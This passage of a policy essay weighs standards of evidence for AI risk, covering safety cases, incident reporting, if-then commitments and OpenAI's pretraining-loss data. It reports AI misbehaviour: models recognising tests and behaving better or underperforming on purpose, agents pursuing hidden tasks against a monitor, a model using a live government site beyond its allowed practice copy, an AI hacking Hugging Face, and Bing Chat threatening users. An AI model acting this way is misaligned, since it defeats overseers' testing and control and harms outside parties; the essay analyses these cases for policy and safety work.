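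Reviewers would get a fairer picture from a random sample of past warnings, including warnings of events that never happened. They could check, for example, whether dangers that officials rated at 20% occurred about one time in five. They would also see the partial successes that Ikani wants counted, such as the extra tanks on the Golan.

Judging officials only by what they knew would reward those who avoided finding out. Reviewers should also ask what an official could easily have learned. By that standard, a health minister in February 2020 who had tested only travellers from Wuhan could not excuse inaction by saying that no local cases had been found.

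## Which standards of evidence for AI danger can be defended

If officials have to state in advance what would change their minds, they need a standard of evidence. Proposals for AI range from waiting until it has caused serious harm to stopping developers from building advanced models until they can show that the models are safe.

### Why the cost of a mistake matters

Science alone can't determine how much evidence to require. In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require stronger evidence that a batch of medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis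 *inductive risk*.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act, as the threshold rule also does. But as Rudner had already pointed out, a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that the probability is 10%.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the problem starts even earlier, when researchers record their data. Her main example was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. AI testers face the same trade-off when they decide whether a model's odd answer was an attempt to deceive.

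In Douglas's view, the consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence someone asks for, but they are not themselves evidence. A tester who worries about AI can reasonably report borderline cases, but should label them so that others can decide whether to count them.

### Waiting for observed harm

Observed harm is hard to fabricate, and it often shows which measure would have helped. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote, would depart from existing rules only once people understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He objected that the discussion was still mostly about hypotheticals.

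Waiting for harm is defensible when the harm starts small, recurs and leaves people able to respond. The EU's ban on nudification apps came after such harm, and a ban can still protect most of the people the apps might otherwise hurt. The standard fails when the first clear harm may be enormous. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine flights 39% of the time, so Challenger's record was weak evidence of safety.

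Casado's question about marginal risk is more useful than his standard because researchers can study it without waiting for a novice to build a weapon. The Active Site trial did this by measuring what AI added to a novice's abilities.

### One high standard for every rule

A government could instead apply the same strict scientific standard to every regulation. This would stop officials from relaxing it for rules they like, or after a recent mistake, as some did over Romania in 1968.

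However, requiring a report should take less evidence than imposing a ban. Also, the usual test of statistical significance is designed mainly to limit false alarms, so a small trial like Active Site's can easily miss a real effect.

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, warned against relying on such tests. His 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, described about 1,000 workers and pensioners from a nickel refinery in South Wales. Over ten years, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with less than one expected. Nobody had identified the chemical responsible, and Hill knew of no similar investigation. He doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

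Strong evidence doesn't always require an experiment, a known mechanism or a second study. But Hill had 27 deaths to explain, and nobody has a comparable count for a loss of control over AI.

### The argument for regulating to get evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a hazard could help them lose a lawsuit. If a government demands evidence but lets companies decide whether to create it, that evidence may take a long time to appear.

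Their solution depends on the difference between process regulation and *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They would accept poor understanding of AI as a reason to delay substantive rules but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing information and usually burden companies much less. For example, if a government requires developers to register every model above a certain level of computing power and sets that level too low, a few companies will fill in unnecessary forms.

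This argument is persuasive for registration, but the two categories are only a rough guide to how much a rule burdens people. Requiring outside assessors to finish testing a model before its release only affects how the developer works, yet it could delay a useful model by months. A ban on one obscure use might burden almost no one. Information is also useful only if it could change a decision, so even a reporting duty needs some reason to suspect danger.

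Some critics fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is supposed to persuade them. Their reply is fair as long as policymakers interpret the information correctly. If companies had to report every failure but not how often their models ran safely, a rare problem could look common.

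### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare the AI debate with those over tobacco and fossil fuels by asking readers to guess the subject of three statements. The statements come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress. They sound alike, but that doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, because the claim that the evidence is too weak could be false about tobacco in 1965 and true about AI in 2024.

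By 1965 the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was very strong. Hill cites a US government committee that had found the link in 36 separate inquiries. Among British doctors, 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers died of lung cancer each year, compared with 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, a 32-fold difference. The death rate rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked. No AI risk that depends on future abilities has evidence close to this.

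Fossil fuels are a closer match to AI. By 1985 scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and understood why it should warm the planet, but they could not yet show clearly that it had. In 1990 the UN's climate panel still thought unequivocal detection of this effect was probably at least a decade away. People who demanded observed warming were therefore asking for evidence that would arrive late, and Irving says the same of people who want the questions about AI settled. Climate scientists, however, had better support for their forecasts than AI forecasters do, because they could rely on well-tested physics.

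The history is a reason to scrutinise an industry's doubts, but it doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the demand for trials of hydroxychloroquine protected patients from a useless and harmful treatment.

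### Matching the evidence to the measure

Hill also gave examples of how much evidence he would want before acting. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that readers have largely ignored them:

- On slight evidence, he might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy.
- On fair evidence, he might replace an oil that probably causes cancer with a safe one in a particular workplace.
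- He would want very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar.

Rosner (2015), a historian of public health, connects the first example with thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, and stresses how great the danger was. Hill himself explained that restricting the drug in the example would do no great harm if he was wrong. Under the threshold rule, both are reasons to act on less evidence.

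Hill may have underestimated the burden of acting on slight evidence. Bendectin, a popular drug for morning sickness, left the American market in 1983 after people sued, claiming that it caused birth defects. Later studies found no such effect, and in 2013 regulators approved a pill with the same ingredients. For the thirty years in between, American women had no approved drug for morning sickness. A measure based on slight evidence should therefore have a review date, and the people it burdens should have a say in how heavy that burden is.

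In a 2024 statement, seventeen scholars took a similar position on AI, asking for a high standard of evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object that five of the seventeen had company ties that the statement did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. Their complaint about vagueness is more serious, because the statement set research milestones, such as a classification of AI risks, with no way to tell when researchers had reached them. An official could therefore keep saying that the evidence was not yet good enough, whatever researchers found.

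The scholars' rule also leaves out how much harm the policy might prevent. A 10% chance of a catastrophe isn't strong evidence that one is coming, but it could justify a costly measure that was likely to work. Phillips and Goodman point out that keeping things as they are is also a decision. That decision can be highly committal too. For example, letting a company publish a downloadable model can't be reversed, so it also needs good evidence.

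With those two changes, a sliding standard is close to the threshold rule, and it has the weakness that worried Narayanan and Kapoor, since even a tiny, poorly supported probability of human extinction seems to justify almost anything. The main protection is to ask for evidence that the proposed measure would reduce the danger, as well as evidence of the danger itself. Someone who wants to halt AI development should be able to explain why a halt would make a catastrophe less likely, rather than only postpone it or leave the work to less careful developers.

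### Precaution and its risks

In its modest form, the precautionary principle means only that officials can't use uncertainty about a danger as an excuse for not acting. Some supporters favor a strong form, which requires officials to restrict an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* argued that policymakers should not wait for science to catch up with AI. It also mentioned 19 major studies of automation, whose forecasts of worldwide job losses ranged from 1.8 million to two billion, so a cautious government still doesn't know which figure to prepare for.

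Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Precautions carry risks too, so the principle forbids them along with the activities they restrict. The swine flu vaccine was a precaution that paralysed some recipients. Restrictions on AI might delay medical discoveries or help a less careful country take the lead. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only some of the risks. Phillips and Goodman add that precautionary rules often replace one decision based on ignorance with the opposite one.

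Some defenders answer that the principle applies only when there is at least some evidence. For example, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* recommends precaution when there is credible evidence of a potentially significant harm. This helps, but much then depends on what counts as credible.

Others limit the principle to catastrophes, as Sunstein was willing to do. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin, the strategy that Tokson recommends, only when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcomes of the other options are both unacceptable and realistic. Maximin is much easier to defend with these limits than as a rule for every nontrivial risk.

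AI seems to meet some of these conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable. But experts disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility, and people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about what they might give up by taking precautions. The precaution also must not carry catastrophic risks of its own. Mandatory incident reports seem to meet that condition, but a worldwide ban is less likely to, because governments might have to enforce it against a nuclear power. With these conditions, the principle gives some support to moderate precautions but can't settle the argument about drastic ones.

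### Making developers show that a model is safe

A government can also place the burden of proof on developers by requiring a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, in response to the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The developer usually knows most about its system and can best afford to study it. If a weak argument keeps the product off the market, the developer also has a reason to look for better evidence.

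But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for over 30 years.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, including David Krueger, set out four kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. Eventually, the developer might also rely on the judgment of AI advisers that had earned people's trust.

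It is getting harder to argue that an AI system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI found when they could no longer rule them out. Arguing that a system is safe because it behaves well has a different problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, and they can and do behave better during tests.

Control looks more promising for present models. METR gave AI agents a hidden task alongside their official one and had another model monitor them for signs of it. How often the monitor caught them depended on how capable the agent and the monitor were. A developer could use such results in a safety case, but would need new ones whenever it deployed a stronger agent.

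Tests of this kind can't show that failures are extremely rare. If a system gets through 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A company whose agents performed a million tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence, by testing alone, that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure, and the results would mean little if the model recognised the tests.

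A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for a safety case for a current model with a stated use and known safeguards. Nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model far more capable than people, so requiring proof that such a model is safe would in effect ban it. Some people want such a ban, but they should defend it as one, with evidence that it would help. A government can also place the burden on developers without demanding proof, by requiring good evidence that a model's risk is below a stated level and having independent reviewers judge whether the developer has provided it.

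### What each kind of evidence can support

Incidents are the best evidence that something can go wrong. The hacking of Hugging Face is enough to justify better security and a duty to report such cases. But we can't work out how often agents break out without knowing how many tests ended safely, and the incident doesn't show that a more capable model would try to take control.

Experiments are better at showing causes, but their results go out of date and their methods can become unreliable. METR used a randomized trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. In a later trial, some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the results probably understated the speedup. A well-designed experiment can still support a specific safeguard, or show that one isn't needed for the models tested.

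Trends in AI abilities help predict when a danger might arrive, which incidents rarely do. They are much less useful for predicting what people or AI systems will do with those abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs to help with AI research are also getting harder to measure. Trends are a good reason to prepare safeguards and schedule new tests.

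Expert judgment is useful when there is little other evidence, and can justify research and monitoring. But experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ too much to support a precise threshold. Theory can identify what to look for, such as an AI system that hides its abilities. But theory alone is a weak basis for a drastic measure, unless it has made successful predictions in similar cases.

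Agreement between these kinds of evidence should count for more than a larger amount of one kind. Hill gave a good deal of weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. He also thought the basic question was whether any other explanation was at least as likely. Someone who gets an ambiguous warning about AI has to ask the same question.

### A current example: the faster fall in OpenAI's loss

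In November 2026 OpenAI published new evidence that AI progress may be speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over every word or part of a word in the text. A lower loss means better predictions.

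OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Using the results, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a new model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen at a rate of about 17% a year since.

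This matters for safety because AI may be speeding up its own development. If it is, models could become dangerous before anyone has learned to control them. But the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed its problems and used two years of human research at once.

The measurement has weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the company changed how it divides text into pieces, which may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of the measurement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a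 range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, and two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching break.

Those indexes may be measuring gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. Pretraining loss leaves those gains out. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies began using reinforcement learning more heavily.

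Suppose an official thought there was a 20% chance that AI was already speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. If the break in the loss is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false, his estimate should rise to 33%. If the lack of a break in the indexes is only two-thirds as likely if it is true as if it is false, his estimate should then fall to 25%. These figures are invented, but a modest change like this seems about right. His standard of evidence determines what he could do about it.

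| Standard | What a government could do on the loss data |
|---|---|
| Observed harm | Nothing, since nobody has yet come to harm from the faster fall |
| One high scientific standard | Nothing binding until researchers confirm the break with comparable data and rule out ordinary catch-up |
| Evidence matched to the measure | Require developers to share comparable data, test new models more often and prepare limits for later use |
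| Strong precautionary principle | Stop training larger models, although the risks of stopping would be a reason not to |
| Precaution against catastrophe only | Possibly limit training for a time, if officials find the path to catastrophe realistic |
| Burden of proof on developers | Hold back the next model until its developer makes an adequate safety case, whatever the loss data show |

Requiring the data seems clearly justified. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. The plot would still not separate the effects of human research from those of AI research, so developers would also have to report how much of the research AI had done.

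A binding limit on the loss itself needs more evidence. Pachocki proposes using the measure to inform shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the plan as a series of common limits, which each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica explains that companies could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Before making such a limit compulsory, a government would need evidence both that the loss was falling faster and that the limit would slow the dangerous abilities.

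## Measures that make sense before the evidence is settled

A government that can't yet justify a binding limit on AI can still prepare for one. It can fix weaknesses that would matter anyway, keep stronger responses available, or collect evidence on whether it needs them. Many AI proposals claim to do at least one of these things, but those claims need checking.

### Three kinds of measure

A *no-regret measure* is worth taking even if the danger it guards against turns out to be imaginary. Fixing a serious flaw in hospital software usually qualifies, since criminals already attack hospitals' computer systems. Classifiers that block questions about biological weapons don't qualify, because if AI could never help anyone make such a weapon, they would only use computing power and inconvenience biologists.

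An *option-preserving measure* keeps a later, stronger response possible. Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* gives the example of a sea wall. A government that doesn't know how far the sea will rise can buy the land now, build the wall only if it proves necessary, and otherwise sell the land. Making swine flu vaccine in 1976 but holding off on vaccinations would have been similar.

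A measure makes sense before the evidence is settled if a later response would be impossible, or much weaker, without it. Delaying the release of a downloadable model until outsiders have tested it meets this standard, because nobody can recall the copies after release. A power to order the developer to withdraw the model later doesn't meet it, because people would still have their copies.

An *evidence-producing measure* gives officials information they can use. Its supporters should be able to name a result that could arrive in time and would change a decision. Requiring companies to report how many tests they ran and how many agents escaped meets this standard, because a rising escape rate could justify stricter rules for test environments. A yearly report on a model's risks may not meet it if the company has replaced the model before anyone reads the report.

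A measure can be sensible without passing all three tests. The land for the sea wall may lose value, so buying it is not a no-regret measure. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) lists no-regret strategies and reversible options as separate ways of dealing with uncertainty. Hallegatte (2010) gives better building norms as an example of a no-regret measure and stricter land-use plans as an example of a reversible one.

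### When "no-regret" measures have costs

Climate economists had trouble with the term "no-regret" long before people working on AI policy adopted it. The UN climate panel (IPCC) defines no-regret options as ways of cutting emissions that pay for themselves even without counting the benefit of less warming. But the panel's *No Regrets Options* reports that most studies had left out some of the side effects and the cost of putting a policy into practice. Insulating a house, for example, can appear to pay for itself if a study leaves out the weeks of building work.

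The term "no-regrets" has become looser in AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. They largely agreed on the need for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. This test is much easier to pass, and fire insurance, for example, would meet it.

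The federation's policy options include a coordination hub for the whole US government, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The federation was right not to call the hub a no-regret measure, because a permanent office for advanced AI risk would be hard to justify if advanced AI proved harmless.

Even so, ordinary benefits make a measure easier to justify. If *B* is the benefit that a measure brings whether or not the danger is real, the threshold rule becomes:

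p > (C − B)/(eL)

Suppose a software security programme costs 12 units, prevents 9 units of ordinary damage and would prevent another 100 in an AI-driven attack. The ordinary savings lower the risk of attack above which the programme is worth its cost from 12% to 3%. The programme is therefore a good buy even when the risk is quite low, but it is not a no-regret measure, because it has a net cost of 3 units if no attack happens.

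### Fifteen goals for producing evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell list 15 goals for governments that want to learn more about AI risks. Governments could:

- set up an institute to study the risks and evaluate AI systems;
- make developers register their advanced systems and document eight other things: each system's intended uses and scale, their own risk assessment, an independent risk assessment, their plans for reducing the risks, the system's effects after release, their security measures, the computing power they use, and any procedure for shutting the system down;
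- give the full documents to the authorities and redacted versions to the public, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors;
- label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents.

These goals are mostly about paperwork. A developer could meet the shutdown goal by writing down that it has no shutdown procedure. The authorities would learn something useful, but they still couldn't shut the system down.

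By Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the goals as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, the institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments. State laws have since filled some of the gaps in the United States.

People who disagree about restricting AI often agree about collecting evidence. In July 2025, the seventeen scholars who had wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy joined three colleagues in recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers. They were more wary than Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell of using computing power or training cost to decide whom the rules cover, but that disagreement matters less for a reporting duty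 than for a ban.

### Incident reports

An incident report lets other developers fix a fault before it causes harm elsewhere. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy didn't load, so the model found and used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them.

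The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents of its own in September and begun a new internal reporting process.

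Some places had mandatory reporting, but it worked poorly for the most important case of the year. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials judged that the hacking of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. A reporting rule that doesn't cover an AI system breaking into another company is too narrow to give much early warning.

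Writing an incident report takes little effort, but investigating the incident properly takes staff, and making it public can bring lawsuits and bad press. Companies therefore have a reason to interpret the duty to report narrowly. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for confidential reports of minor incidents and public reports of serious ones. Even opponents of stricter rules, such as Lofgren and Eshoo, have supported the principle.

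People disagree more about who should report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that covering only the largest developers misses downloadable models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Their concern is well founded, but a downloaded model may have no company monitoring it, so victims and security researchers would have to file many of the reports, often knowing little about the model involved.

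### Outside testers and whistleblowers

Outside testing already takes several forms, including the UK AI Security Institute's early access to models, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, and the auditors that six companies promised the White House. Testing can delay a release, and each outsider with access to an unreleased model might leak it. Testers should publish how long they had, because a clean report after two days with a model is much weaker evidence than one after two months. They should also publish what they could examine, who paid them, and whether the company could suppress bad results.

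Independent researchers have to try to break safeguards to find out whether they work, but many developers' terms of service forbid this, so the researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise by developers not to punish people who do such research in good faith and report what they find responsibly. A safe harbour would be a small burden on developers, though they would need rules to stop people from passing off misuse as research.

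Whistleblower laws protect employees who know about a danger that their company has not disclosed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell found such protections in China and the EU in early 2025, and California has since added its own. Two risks that may worry companies, false accusations and lost trade secrets, are small if the employee reports to a regulator rather than the press. The wording of the law matters more, because few AI dangers are illegal yet, and a law that covers only reports of violations would not protect an employee who reports the others.

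### Stronger defences for software and biology

Governments can also make AI misuse less harmful without regulating AI itself. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to attack a computer system or obtain biological materials to act on it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities, as some already do voluntarily. Holden Karnofsky points out in the appendix to his 2024 paper on AI commitments that sufficient restrictions on such materials could make some weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice.

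Screening orders and repairing software would both help against people who don't use AI, so they come closer to being no-regret measures than most AI rules do. But screening slows legitimate orders, and a supplier that screens can lose business to one that doesn't. Software owners have to test each repair, because a rushed update can itself cause a failure. As they fix the worst flaws, each further repair brings less benefit unrelated to AI, and at some point only the threat from AI can justify another.

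The case for resilience appeals to people who dislike restrictions. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries better able to absorb AI accidents could gain a growing competitive advantage. That is plausible for frequent, moderate accidents, but resilience is little help with a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

### Plans, staff and the power to halt

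RAND has also run exercises in which officials respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of them, in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. Each exercise in the series lasts two hours, according to RAND's Girven, so these ten took about 240 hours of the participants' time in total, plus preparation. That is little time for a chance to discover problems such as two agencies each expecting the other to take charge.

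The measures that participants request after a crisis exercise can cost much more than the exercise itself. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Tougher infrastructure is expensive, unlike the plan, and an exercise built around a disaster can't show how likely that disaster is.

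Governments also need staff who can understand warnings. Krishnamurthy's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report* summarises a report which found that most knowledge of AI sits in private companies, leaving governments with little expertise to design or enforce rules. Some governments have therefore left safety to the companies. Hiring experts before they are needed keeps options open, because an agency can't recruit and train a team at short notice. But the government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries, and experts who expect to return to the industry may be lenient with it.

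An AI developer must be able to stop every copy of its system that it controls, and should practise doing so. Officials need a law that sets out who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long, and that provides for a quick appeal. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the American government already had some power of this kind.

The objections to such a power are serious. An official could use it against a company he disliked, and customers who rely on the system would lose it without warning. A time limit, a right of appeal, and backup systems for hospitals and power companies would reduce the harm. Creating the power requires much less evidence of danger than using it does, but people who distrust the government that will hold it can reasonably oppose creating it at all.

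### How if-then commitments work

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated observation is made. Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds are examples. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the general idea that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until certain protections are in place. People who expect the danger soon and people who never expect it can both accept this, since the sceptics think they are agreeing to little more than some tests.

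Karnofsky helped develop the idea. He now works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, so he has a stake in its success.

His main example is a commitment about models that could help someone with a college education but no relevant expertise make and release a catastrophic weapon. It applies to any model whose advice would give this person, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

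Nobody can safely run that experiment. Karnofsky suggests recording how human experts advise novices on harmless laboratory work, then checking whether a model can answer the same questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a score of 80 on this test would mean a model had the dangerous ability. Scores are rising by 5 points a month and the protections take six months to build. Work on them must then start when a model scores 50, which is 80 − (5 × 6). The commitment might run like this:

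1. At 50, the company informs the regulator within a week, gives outside testers access and starts building the protections.
2. At 70, it releases no new model until the testers have tried and failed to get dangerous advice from it.
3. If the protections are not ready when a model reaches 80, the company stops deployment and further development until they are.
4. If a laboratory trial later shows that the test exaggerated the danger, the company may raise the trigger after publishing its reasons.

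Karnofsky calls the early start at 50 a "buffer". Its size depends on a forecast of how fast scores will rise. If they start rising by 10 points a month, a model goes from 50 to 80 in three months, when the protections are only half built. Starting at 20 would have been early enough, but many harmless models might score 20.

### How triggers fail

The most convincing trigger for action may come too late, as the results of Active Site's laboratory trial would have. California's reporting threshold had a similar problem because it was too high.

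A company can also game a trigger if it writes, runs and marks the test itself. It could keep the score low by giving the model poor instructions or no tools. Independent testers with secret questions would make this harder, but a model could still recognise the test and perform worse on purpose, so a trigger should also count evidence from real use, such as incident reports.

Finally, a commitment might not require anyone to act. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to replace these commitments in the long run. But he also suggested that early commitments could include an exception for when a less careful rival is about to overtake the company, much like the one OpenAI later adopted. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. A stronger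 commitment would name the person responsible and set a deadline, after which the protections would start automatically unless that person published reasons for stopping them.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that AI companies should pause now. It lists commitments people might have made in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deception, and says that AI models have since done or nearly done the things on the list. The exercise is a good check on whether people keep moving the line as AI approaches it. But some 2020 triggers for a pause would have been badly chosen, since a model can produce something that looks like deception without being dangerous. People should be free to correct a trigger, preferably before a model reaches it.

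If-then commitments also suit only some dangers. Karnofsky excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.

### Planning for many possible futures

A government that doesn't trust any forecast can look for a plan that works tolerably well under most of them. National Academies (2025) advised decision-makers to create AI policies that suit a variety of technical advances and timetables. RAND's Robert Lempert uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which people don't know, or don't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to.

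RAND's method for such cases is *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They run a computer model of the plan under thousands of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it and run the model again. A good plan often includes signposts to watch for and actions to take if they appear, so it can contain if-then commitments.

The earlier invented example illustrates the idea with a possible loss of 1,000, a light measure, a heavy measure and a coming test result. The table gives the average total loss, including the cost of the measures, at three estimates of the risk.

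| Plan | 3% risk | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Light measure only | 27 | 76 | 216 |
| Heavy measure only, now | 132 | 160 | 240 |
| Both measures now | 134 | 154 | 210 |
| Light measure now, heavy one after a positive test | 36 | 80 | 203 |

The last plan is never more than about 10 units worse than the best one, so people who disagree about the risk could all accept it. Above a risk of about 32%, taking both measures at once becomes better. The plan also depends on the test arriving in time, so an official who adopts it can watch for a higher risk estimate or a delay in the test.

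*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied the method to AI and jobs, testing 81 combinations of incentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. Whatever the policy's aim, the best combinations all strongly encouraged firms to improve processes they had already automated. The study is about growth and inequality, and analysts would have much less data for a model of catastrophe. Running a model thousands of times also doesn't help if every run leaves out the same danger, as Israeli intelligence left out a limited Egyptian attack in 1973.

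### Whether light measures are too little or too much

People who want a halt to AI development fear that light measures will replace the restrictions they think necessary, because a legislature that has passed a disclosure law can say it has dealt with the problem. New York's law gives this fear some support, since the governor's amendments removed the ban on risky releases and left mainly disclosure requirements. However, she might have vetoed the stricter bill, which would have left the state without either the ban or the disclosure requirements.

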